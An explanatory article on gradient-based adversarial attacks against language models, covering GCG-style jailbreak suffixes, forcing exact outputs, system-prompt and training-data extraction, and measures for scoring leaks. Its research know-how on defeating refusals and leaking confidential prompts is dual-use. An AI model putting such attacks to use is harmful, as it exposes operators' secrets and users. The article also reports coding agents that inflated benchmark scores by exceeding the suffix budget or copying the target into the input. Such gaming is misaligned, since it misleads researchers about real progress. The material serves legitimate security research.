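# Gradient-based attacks that make language models reproduce confidential or memorised text

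## How gradients find adversarial strings

A large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given all the text before it, and a chatbot builds its answer one piece at a time from these predictions. A gradient-based attack is an automatic search for a short string that, when placed in the model's input, makes the model produce an output chosen in advance. The search uses the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to calculate which changes to the string make that output more probable. Early versions fooled programs that sort texts into categories, and the best-known use today is to get around the training that makes chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The chosen output can also be text that somebody wants to keep private, such as a chatbot's hidden instructions or a passage from its training data.

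### Tokens, probabilities and access

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model family from Meta that many of the experiments below use, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The smallest Llama 2 model turns each token number into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training, and computes everything else from these embeddings. It outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

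The model's input usually starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's message. A chat template adds tokens that mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. Someone typing into a chat window therefore controls only a stretch in the middle of the input.

A program turns the model's probabilities into text by choosing one token at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. What a success rate means therefore depends on the decoding method. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack that most later work in the field starts from. The researchers set the temperature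 to zero for the ChatGPT and Claude models they tested. For Google's PaLM-2 they left sampling on, examined eight answers to each request, and counted a success if any complied.

White-box access means having the model's weights, which let an attacker compute its gradients. Black-box access means only being able to send text and read replies, as a customer of a commercial service does. Some services fall in between because they return a few probabilities with the text. The attack of Zou and colleagues needs white-box access to at least one model, but a string found on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer.

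### Jailbreaking and its usual target

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Jailbreaking means wording the input so that the model complies anyway. Before 2023, people mostly did this by hand, inventing role-plays and cover stories until one worked. Zou and colleagues left the request unchanged and appended a 20-token suffix, which a program then optimised.

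Zou and colleagues optimised the suffix to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model which has begun to agree will probably carry on agreeing. The full text of a harmful answer is a poor target for jailbreaking, because many different answers would serve the attacker and the model may find another wording far more natural than the attacker's. A full answer also fits only one request, while the attacker would like a suffix that works for many. Targeting just the first token, "Sure", constrained the model too little, because a suffix could raise that token's probability by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

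This makes the usual jailbreak target a bet. The search optimises a few words, and the attacker hopes that the rest follows.

### The token-forcing loss

The text that the search tries to make the model output is the target text. The search scores a candidate string by the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target text, which is the token-forcing loss:

L = −log p(t₁ | input) − log p(t₂ | input, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | input, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)

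Here t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target, and "input" means everything the model reads before it answers (system prompt, template, request and adversarial string). If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3, using natural logarithms. The loss would be zero if the model gave the target a probability of 1. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of target tokens, so losses can be compared only within the same set-up.

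The loss is a proxy for whether the model outputs the target text. If the summed loss is below 0.69, the target as a whole has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too, and greedy decoding must reproduce it. Above 0.69, the loss alone does not determine whether greedy decoding will reproduce the target. For example, if a target has 16 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the loss is 1.69. Greedy decoding outputs the text every time, and sampling at the model's own probabilities outputs it about once in five attempts. If instead 15 of the 16 tokens are certain and the other has probability 0.3, while an incorrect token has probability 0.6 at that position, the loss is lower, at 1.20, but greedy decoding picks the incorrect token every time.

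### One step of GCG

Minimising this loss is hard because the input is discrete. Image attacks can change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but text can only change by replacing whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Even testing every single-token swap in one suffix would take 640,000 runs of the model.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, uses a quick estimate to choose which token swaps to test on the model. It starts from a placeholder suffix and runs one forward pass to get the loss, then one backward pass to get the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the suffix's embeddings. If g is the gradient at some position, the estimated change in loss from replacing token a with token b there is g · (e_b − e_a), where e_a and e_b are the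 two tokens' embeddings. This is a sum of products, which the computer can calculate for all 640,000 swaps at once.

For each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps in total. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the model on each resulting suffix to compute its true loss. The suffix with the lowest true loss replaces the current one, and the step repeats, 500 times in the original experiments. The published algorithm makes this replacement even when the new suffix has a higher loss than the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

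A toy example shows why it matters to check candidate tokens against the true loss. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the search is replacing a single token, currently at (0, 0). The true loss at a point (x, y) is 3 + (x − 1)² + y², which is 4 at the current token and lowest at (1, 0). The gradient at the current token is (−2, 0), so the estimated change in loss from moving to (x, y) is −2x.

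| Candidate | Embedding | Loss predicted by the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | (1, 0.8) | 2 | 3.64 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 3 | 3.25 |

The gradient ranks the candidates in the reverse of the correct order. It measures the slope at (0, 0) and assumes that slope stays constant, however far away the new token is. Candidate A scores well because it is distant, even though half of the move goes sideways and up the wall of the bowl. Following the gradient alone would raise the loss from 4 to 5.5, but GCG tests all three candidates and picks C. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score combines the direction of a swap with its size, so a large, badly aimed swap can outrank a small, well-aimed one. The paper proposes judging direction before size.

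Computing the true loss can correct the gradient's mistakes only among the shortlisted candidates. With a shortlist of two, C would have been left out and the search would have chosen B. This is a reason to keep a long shortlist. The gradient need not be very accurate, because it only has to get good candidates onto that list. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and is otherwise unchanged. The prediction can be rough because the final choice still uses exact losses.

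The checks take up most of the search's time. A backward pass is commonly estimated to take twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient accounts for under 1% of the work in a step and the 512 checks for nearly all the rest. A full run of 500 steps makes 256,000 checks. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), who built the software library *TROPT* to run and compare these searches, timed 500 steps against Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on one GPU. Their version took about 60 minutes on average and a popular older implementation about 149, with practically the same final loss. Each check also takes more computation as the combined length of the input and target grows, so long documents are slower to extract.

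Zou and colleagues looked for one suffix that works for many requests by summing the losses over several of them. Their method uses the summed gradients to shortlist token replacements, then picks the replacement with the lowest summed true loss. It adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. For each model, they optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attacker who does not know an input exactly can similarly average the loss over possible versions of it.

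### Searching among embeddings instead

Another family of methods avoids jumps between tokens by using ordinary gradient descent to adjust the model's input embeddings, which are continuous. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that produce the output the searcher wants but do not correspond to any tokens. A soft prompt cannot be typed into a chat window and does not carry over to a model with different embeddings. The method must therefore convert the vectors to tokens at some point, but rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest tokens removes most of its effect.

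Rounding after every step can also stall the search. Suppose two tokens lie on a line at 0 and 1, and the search starts at 0 and moves by 0.2 each time. Rounding returns it to 0 after every move, so it never reaches 1. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called PEZ, which keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step, PEZ rounds the copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded point, and applies that gradient to the copy. In the example, the copy moves through 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, which rounds to 1, so the token changes. Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly to find text prompts that reproduce a given picture in an image generator, and it did well at this with as few as eight tokens.

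Making a model output an exact text is a harder test of an attack. Zou and colleagues took 100 harmful strings and searched for an input that would make the model output each one word for word. Strings in the full collection are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. The optimised tokens formed the entire user message. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) later compared 33 published optimisers on five open models, giving each optimiser the same amount of computation and using random ten-token strings as targets.

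| Method | What it changes at each step | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B (Zou and colleagues) | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat (Zou and colleagues) | Mean loss at equal compute (Panfilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Continuous embeddings, rounded to tokens | 0% | 0% | about 11 |
| GBDA | Continuous weights over the vocabulary | 0% | 0% | about 11 |
| AutoPrompt | One token, at a position fixed beforehand | 25% | 3% | 9.24 |
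| GCG | One token, at any position | 88% | 57% | 4.43 |

PEZ replaces each optimised embedding with the nearest token without testing other candidates, and that token may affect the target's probability quite differently from the embedding. This is a likely cause of the zeros, though neither comparison isolates it. More recent results show that the zeros from these two methods are weak evidence about continuous search in general.

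### From AutoPrompt to the optimisers of 2026

GCG grew out of work with milder aims. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to fool a classifier that sorted news articles by topic, showed that one backward pass could estimate the effect of every possible character swap without testing each one. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of estimate to find trigger words that would bring out what a language model already knew, such as whether a film review is favourable. At each step it picked one position, used the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, and ran the model on each to find the best. GCG differs only in spreading its candidates over all positions at once. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step, so the gap between 25% and 88% in the table comes from that change. A plausible explanation is that AutoPrompt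 wastes a step whenever it picks a position where the current token is already a good one.

Dozens of variants of GCG followed. MAC, from Zhang and Wei's *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024), steadies the search by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier steps. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) questioned whether adversarial tokens belong at the end of the prompt. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they tried five adversarial tokens at every possible position, with 100 GCG steps per position, and the end never gave the lowest loss. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps the GCG step but replaces one long run with many short ones, then selects which suffixes to continue.

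Most such papers report a gain over GCG, but the gains do not always hold when the methods are tested under the same conditions. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, skip the suffix positions whose gradient suggests that the current token is fine. They reported runs up to 1.5 times faster and a success rate of 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 54% for GCG. In the equal-compute comparison by Panfilov and colleagues, the same method ended with a mean loss of 5.18, worse than GCG's 4.43. The first result is for jailbreaks and the second is for random strings, which are the closer guide for somebody whose target is an exact text.

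Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimisers on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, giving each about as much compute as one original GCG run, and ranked them by the loss they reached on jailbreak openings. PAL, a GCG variant that draws candidates slightly differently, ranked best, with an average rank of about 3. MAC followed at about 3.5 and GCG at about 4.5. PEZ and GBDA trailed, and HotFlip was last by a clear margin. RAL, which is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, ranked about fifth, level with GCG. The gradient does help, since PAL beat RAL by about two places and a gap of 1.5 was enough for statistical significance, but much of the attacks' success evidently comes from testing many swaps and keeping the best.

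An ordinary customer still could not run RAL, because computing the token-forcing loss requires the probability of the target text, which a service that returns only replies does not provide. Papers sometimes treat "gradient-free" and "black-box" as the same claim, but a gradient-free attack can still need probabilities that the service does not return.

By 2026 AI agents had begun to design the optimisers. Panfilov and colleagues gave a coding agent, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of the 33 published methods and had it write new ones, test them and try again about a hundred times. The best two reached a mean loss of 1.85 on targets the agent had not seen. Some of the improvement over GCG can be matched by tuning alone. Automatic adjustment of GCG's settings lowered its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, and the best of the older methods, once tuned, reached 2.51. On Llama-2-7B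 the agent's best two methods did no better than untuned GCG. Panfilov and colleagues found that the agent mostly recombined known parts and produced no fundamentally new algorithm. In a separate run, once the agent stopped finding genuine improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the allowed budget and reused earlier solutions. This lowered the reported loss but did not improve results on held-out targets, so readers should check that compared methods used the same suffix length, computation and starting point.

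The strongest new methods optimise continuous quantities and are based on ADC, which starts with a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually reduces it to one. Unlike PEZ, ADC already matched GCG, at 4.47, before any agent modified it. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports a similar loop run against a new defence, where the successful attack was also developed from a continuous optimiser.

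Better optimisers do not fix one weakness of jailbreaking, the stock opening "Sure, here is" that suffixes are optimised to produce. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed, varied the other parts of the attack, and tested each suffix on 100 requests it had not been optimised for. Other loss functions brought no consistent gain. Replacing the stock opening with an answer from a copy of the model stripped of its refusals raised the median success by more than half. The stock opening had limited the attack because researchers had written it and the model was not inclined to say it.

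## How the goal changes from breaking a rule to copying a text

A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any answer that complies with the request, so its chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all such answers. A harmful answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of only about 10⁻⁷⁷, but the jailbreak can still be likely to succeed because many other answers would also comply. An attacker who wants a confidential text needs one particular output, so the chance of success is the probability of that output alone. *PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for extracting the system prompts of chatbots, calls this goal "much stricter" than jailbreaking because the output has to match word for word.

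### What the loss measures

Attacks can use the token-forcing loss both to break a rule and to copy a text, but with different targets. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) counts an attempt to elicit an exact string as successful only if greedy decoding outputs the whole string. For a harmful request, it targets only an agreeing opening and requires the reply to continue past it.

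In jailbreaking, a low loss therefore does not always mean a successful attack. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, point out that a model can produce the forced opening exactly and then refuse to continue. A model can also comply without using the target opening, and Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success. Other loss functions can fail too. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, tried to stop Llama 2 from refusing by making a list of stock refusals improbable. The optimised strings made it refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, a style the list did not cover.

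Copying removes most of this gap because the target text is what the attacker wants, so what the model writes afterwards hardly matters. Geiping and colleagues found that a model may disown a forced insult in its next sentence. A similar reversal after the opening would spoil a jailbreak, but the attacker would still have the system prompt if the model apologised after printing it.

Forcing an exact string is also harder for the optimiser than jailbreaking. Zou and colleagues found that on Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt forced far fewer exact strings than GCG but was almost as good at jailbreaking, getting the model to comply with 95% of harmful requests compared with GCG's 99%. A fairly weak search was enough for the jailbreak.

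However, making a model output an exact string is not always harder than making it comply with a harmful request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests, about the same as its rate on the exact strings. A likely reason is that the string test had no harmful request in the input, so the search did not have to overcome the refusals Meta had trained into the model. The strings were also short.

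### What each extra token costs

If each token of a text has probability p given the tokens before it, a text of T tokens has probability pᵀ. This is the chance that sampling from the model's own probabilities produces the whole text in one attempt.

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 830 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 10⁻³⁶% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.02% |
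| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 44% |

A jailbreak opening is about ten tokens long. *MARAGE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the model's context before it answers. By comparison, documents in the longest of its four test collections average 830 tokens.

A probability of 0.99 per token corresponds to a mean loss of 0.01. At that level, sampling can reproduce an opening but will almost never reproduce a long document in full. An even chance of getting all 830 tokens requires about 0.9992 per token. A mean loss is therefore of little use unless the paper also gives the length of the target.

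In real texts, some tokens are harder to reproduce than others. Hu and colleagues argue that once a model has produced the first few tokens of a document, it is more likely to produce the rest, so the difficulty is concentrated at the start. A single improbable token, such as an unusual name, can still lower the chance of reproducing the whole text as much as hundreds of slightly uncertain ones.

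An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use this formula to calculate how many attempts a given text needs. Two attempts give better than even odds for the 100-token text at 37%, while the 830-token text at 0.02% needs about 2,900 attempts to reach even odds. Repetition helps most when the attacker can recognise the right answer, and Hayes and colleagues note that people can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means.

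Greedy decoding reproduces the text whenever the right token ranks first at each step. If each of the 830 tokens has a probability of 0.6, and so ranks first, greedy decoding outputs the text every time, while sampling has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

Many services use a temperature between these two extremes. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token with probability 0.99 and a single rival at 0.01 then rises to 0.9999. Over 830 such tokens, the chance of reproducing the whole text rises from 0.02% to about 92%. The same string, model and document can therefore give a success rate near zero, about 92% or 100%, depending on the temperature, which is not part of the attack.

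Hayes and colleagues give a real example of greedy decoding missing a text. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The first 36 tokens of the continuation all ranked first, but the 37th ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the rest of its output differed from the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

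Greedy decoding and sampling also give different extraction rates over whole collections of text. Hayes and colleagues tried 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model in the same family. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling could extract 9% given enough attempts. With few attempts, sampling did worse than greedy decoding, and it took about 17 samples per email before 1.3% of the emails had at least an even chance of appearing. The greedy rate can therefore understate how much a persistent attacker obtains and overstate how much an ordinary user sees.

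Deciding from these probabilities whether extraction succeeded requires a threshold. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines exact success under greedy decoding as the generated text being identical to the target, and under sampling as the target having a probability above a chosen minimum. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets that minimum at 0.1%. At that level, a 50-token text passes if each token has a probability of about 0.87, whereas an 830-token text needs about 0.992 per token.

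### Where the text is and who knows it

The arithmetic is the same wherever the target text comes from, but the meaning of a success is not.

A system prompt or retrieved document is in the model's context, where the operator put it and the attacker cannot see it. Hui and colleagues assume an attacker with only black-box access, who cannot compute the loss on the real text without knowing that text. The attacker therefore optimises the attack string on shadow prompts, which are readable stand-ins, and on a shadow model whose gradients are available. Because the attacker finishes the string before trying it on the secret, the string cannot contain the secret. If a long and distinctive secret then appears in the reply, it almost certainly leaked from the context. The operator can confirm the leak by comparing the two texts, but the attacker has no original to compare with the reply and may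 not know which parts are right.

Operators who test their own systems can spoil this evidence. Because they know the system prompt, they could optimise a string on it directly, but the search might then find a string that spells out the prompt instead of one that makes the model copy it. To check for this, the operator can keep the string, change the secret in the prompt and run the model again. A string that causes copying will make the model output the new secret.

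If a model has retained a passage from its training data, the passage is stored in its weights. Here the tester already has the text and wants to find out whether the model can reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tested this by giving the model the beginning of each passage. A tester with access to gradients can instead search for an input that makes the model produce the passage. If the search succeeds, the tester learns nothing new about the passage, but the result may be evidence about the model, depending on how much of the text the input supplied. It does not show that someone without the text could obtain it, because they would have no target to optimise for. A failed search does not show that the model has forgotten the text, because a better optimiser might have found a suitable input.

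The target text may also not be in the system at all. In that case, the attacker writes the text and searches for an input string that makes the model output it. The attack reveals nothing confidential, because the attacker wrote the text. Success shows control over the model's output, which matters if a person trusts that output or a program acts on it.

These experiments can look alike in a paper because each may report an optimised string, a low loss and an exact match. A reader should check whether the search had access to the target text and whether the model had any other source for it.

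### Goals beyond jailbreaking

Geiping and colleagues were the first to survey what gradient search could do besides jailbreaking, and most of their goals involve text that the attacker supplies. They mainly attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was small enough to attack quickly and had extensive safety training. They ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps, with up to 512 candidates per step. They used an old default system prompt that Meta had dropped because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

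For each string, Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies and averaged the share of the target text that each contained. Their success rate therefore measures overlap, and only a rate of 100% guarantees exact copies. A rate of 90% could mean that 45 replies contained the whole target and five contained none of it, or that all 50 contained nine-tenths of it.

| Goal | Text that the search tried to force | Optimised tokens | Result on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
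|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number sequence | Random digits chosen in advance | 256 | 100%, against 0% without the string |
| Planted link | A web address, in reply to a request for a translation | 256 | The model reliably gave the address |
| False refund | A promise of a full refund and a request for bank details | 64 | 100% |
| Endless reply | A two-word greeting, repeated 24 times | 64 | Replies averaged 6,019 tokens, against 128 normally |

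The number sequence is the clearest test because digits are harmless and the model would never answer with them unprompted. Strings made only of punctuation and other non-alphabetic tokens also reached 100%, while strings built from single characters reached 31%.

For the planted link, Geiping and colleagues restricted the search to Chinese characters. A user who cannot read Chinese might paste such a string into a chatbot for translation and receive the attacker's link. One of the addresses was probably in Llama 2's training data, but another was new to the model, so the attack can make a model output text it has not memorised.

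In the refund test, the model played a car dealer's assistant told never to give refunds, whatever the complaint. With the string in place, it promised a customer a full refund for a $100,000 Honda Civic. Other strings were less effective. One for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 41%, and one made of non-alphabetic tokens scored about 10% on the smaller model.

The attack that produces endless replies works more like a jailbreak, because the attacker has no interest in the greeting. Forcing the repetition makes the model leave its usual chat format, after which it produces gibberish and fails to stop. Greedy decoding made the replies longer, at 14,613 tokens. The loss measured whether the model produced the greeting, but Geiping and colleagues judged the attack by the length of the reply. They also found strings that make the model repeat its system prompt, which is the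 only one of their goals described here that involves copying text the attacker has not seen.

Geiping and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can enter free text can obtain almost any output. Their experiments support this for short targets on a few open models, where they had access to the weights and often tested only one example per goal. They do not show that the same holds for long texts. When they varied the length of the number sequence, longer targets needed longer attack strings, and the string may have to grow faster than the target. The measurements were noisy, and a better optimiser could change the relationship.

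The attack string has to grow to some extent as the target text gets longer, because greedy decoding gives exactly one output for each input. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so they can produce at most that many texts. There are 32,000⁸³⁰ possible texts of 830 tokens, so 20-token strings can produce only a tiny fraction of them. A 20-token string therefore almost certainly can't produce an arbitrary text of that length unless the model gets the text from its context or its weights. Tests of memorisation that use short prompts rely on this limit.

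### Random strings as a test of the optimiser

The random-target experiment in *Claudini* stays within this limit. The optimiser has 15 tokens to force each ten-token target, with no request or other text around the string. The experiment excludes control tokens and sequences that would change when converted to text and back.

Comparing methods on random targets isolates how well each one lowers the loss through search, because the targets have no meaning or predictable pattern to exploit. With a natural sentence, a method could also benefit from the sentence's meaning, and the model already assigns some words a higher probability after others.

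The researchers also removed parts of existing methods that help only with jailbreaks. PGD, one of these methods, normally gives the first target token five times the weight of the others, which suits a jailbreak. Copying an exact text fails if any token is wrong, so the researchers weighted all tokens equally. They also dropped penalties for refusals and models that judge how harmful an answer is. A method that does badly on random strings may therefore still work well for jailbreaks.

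The task is much harder on some models than others. With the same amount of computation, GCG reached a mean loss of 1.78 on Gemma-2-2B and 7.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The ranking of methods also varies by model. ADC, which searches over blends of tokens, reached a much lower loss than GCG on Gemma-2-2B (0.27 against 1.78) but a higher one on Llama-2-7B (6.63 against 4.15). One optimiser's failure on one model is therefore weak evidence that a better search would also fail.

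A model can produce a forced text by copying it from the attack string. The researchers also set a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to design optimisers. Within eight attempts, the agent found that a 15-token string has room for the 10-token target, and it put the target in the starting string. Its mean loss on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B fell to 0.04, against 0.26 for the best method that Claude Opus 4.6 designed. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it did not improve the search. The same shortcut could inflate a claim of extraction, so anyone judging a match on a short text should check whether the input already contains that text, whole or in pieces.

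## Scoring a leak

Once an attack has produced a reply, the tester has to decide how much of the secret it contains, and different measures can give opposite answers. Suppose a dentist's chatbot has this 20-word system prompt:

*You are a booking assistant for a dentist. Never offer discounts above ten percent. Send all complaints to the manager.*

Three attacks produce three different replies. The first reply opens with "Hello! Here are my instructions" and then gives the whole prompt. The second paraphrases the prompt as "You schedule appointments at a dental practice. Price cuts must not exceed ten percent. Pass every complaint to the manager." The third repeats only the prompt's first two sentences, word for word.

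### What each measure counts

Exact match requires the reply to equal the secret, and substring match requires the whole secret to appear unbroken somewhere in the reply. Hui and colleagues use both and remove punctuation before comparing. Both tests are all-or-nothing, so the partial copy fails both even though it reveals the discount rule.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A simple version counts word edits and divides by the number of words in the longer text, so identical texts score 0. The copy with the greeting has 25 words, five of them extra, so its distance is 0.20.

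ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the paraphrase, this sequence is "you, a, ten, percent, to, the, manager". ROUGE-L recall divides its length by the length of the secret, giving 7/20, or 35%. The F-score also accounts for the amount of extra text in the reply.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares runs of one to four consecutive words. For each run length, it calculates the share of the reply's runs that also occur in the secret. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the secret.

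The last row of the table uses the longest unbroken run of shared words to approximate the overlap on which Geiping and colleagues base their success rate.

| Measure | Greeted copy | Paraphrase | Partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No | No |
| Substring match | Yes | No | No |
| Edit distance (0 = identical) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 100% | 35% | 70% |
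| ROUGE-L F-score | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Longest shared run, as a share of the secret | 100% | 15% | 70% |

The paraphrase scores worst on every measure that gives the replies different scores, yet it discloses everything the prompt tells the chatbot to do. The partial copy scores far better but omits the rule about complaints.

Geiping and colleagues report a success rate of 90.4% for a string that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat repeat system prompts that were not used to optimise the string. This rate is an average overlap, so it does not mean that nine in ten prompts leaked.

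Semantic similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The score depends on the embedding model, but a good one should give the dental paraphrase a high score.

Unrelated or wrong reconstructions can score well. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the key terms of each system prompt, such as its tools, roles and constraints, and counted how many of them each reconstruction contained. For software agents, some reconstructions with none of these terms still scored up to 74 out of 100 on semantic similarity. A score therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between the secret and a made-up prompt for the same kind of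 product.

Measures of word overlap can also miss a reversal of meaning. In the dental prompt, changing "Never" to "Always" leaves ROUGE-L recall at 95%. Li and colleagues compared two versions of an instruction to check a user's calendar. One kept the wording but told the agent to refuse each step, and the other paraphrased the instruction faithfully. The reversed version scored higher on ROUGE-L (84 to 27), on BLEU (59 to 3) and on BERTScore (97 to 87), which compares token embeddings. Li and colleagues recommend embeddings of whole texts instead, but their comparison does not include these, so it does not show that they would rank the two versions correctly.

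A language model can also score a leak. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to rate each reply from 1 to 10 against the true prompt. *PSM* (2025) uses a yes-or-no judgement, with yes only for replies that fully preserve the meaning, so the partial copy should fail. A model judge can recognise a reversed rule, but its scores depend on the model and on how researchers word the question.

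### Why percentages from different papers cannot be compared

Papers sometimes use the name "exact match" for different tests. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, count an exact match if every sentence of the prompt appears somewhere in the reply. A reply that adds a greeting to a full copy of the prompt passes this test but fails the exact match of Hui and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues keep punctuation and capitals, so a copy with a single changed capital letter fails their test.

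To allow for such trivial differences, Zhang and colleagues also count a guess as an approximate match if its ROUGE-L recall is at least 90%. On 153 role-playing prompts given to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same set of guesses scored 14.4% on exact match and 76.5% on approximate match.

Thresholds also differ. *RAGLeak* (2026) counts an extraction as successful if ROUGE-L exceeds 0.5, while *PSM* requires recall above 0.9 or a positive verdict from its judge. The partial copy passes only the lower threshold.

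Even the direction of a scale can differ between papers. Hui and colleagues give identical texts an edit distance of 0, whereas in *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) a value near 1 means near-verbatim copying. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) says it uses Hui and colleagues' four measures but lists ROUGE-L in place of edit distance.

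The number of queries matters as much as the measure. Hui and colleagues tested 50 real applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, and recovered 42% of the system prompts exactly with one query and 68% by combining the replies to several. For rival methods that used more than one query, they counted a success if any reply matched, but a real attacker could not tell which reply matched without the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues sent up to 105 queries per prompt, but their method had to choose one guess without access to the original.

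The decoding method can change the result by a similar amount. When Hui and colleagues attacked Llama 2, the exact-match rate was 97.1% with beam search and 55.7% with sampling. Beam search keeps several likely partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable complete one.

The secrets also vary in length and in how similar they are to one another. The average prompt length in the five collections of Hui and colleagues ranges from 23 to 190 tokens, while the prompts of Li and colleagues range from about 100 to more than 4,000. Collections of similar secrets are also easier to extract. When Hui and colleagues adapted GCG to prompt extraction and tested it on OPT, an open model from Meta, it recovered 98.4% of the role-playing prompts exactly but only 0.3% of a set of finance prompts. They attribute the high figure to the common pattern of the role-playing prompts, which makes it easier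 to find one string that works for all of them.

Two attacks are comparable only if they have been tested on the same secrets, with the same decoding method, number of queries and measure of success. Comparing the main success rates from each attack's own paper doesn't show which attack is better unless the papers used the same setup.

### Telling a true leak from an invented one

All of these measures require the original text, which an outsider usually lacks. A language model asked for its instructions can also invent plausible ones.

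The usual check is whether repeated attempts agree. If a model is copying a real text, different questions should produce the same words, while inventions should vary. Based on this idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew. This estimator predicted how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, given that extraction and others of the same prompt. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for every model they examined except Alpaca-7B, an early open model, where the figure was about 80%. This also held for the role-playing prompts, which they had not used in training the estimator.

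*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler consistency score. It is the average of two similarities between embedded replies, one between repeated attempts with the same kind of question and one between attempts with different kinds. An extraction counts as successful if it scores at least 0.7. For known prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with the similarity between the extraction and the true prompt.

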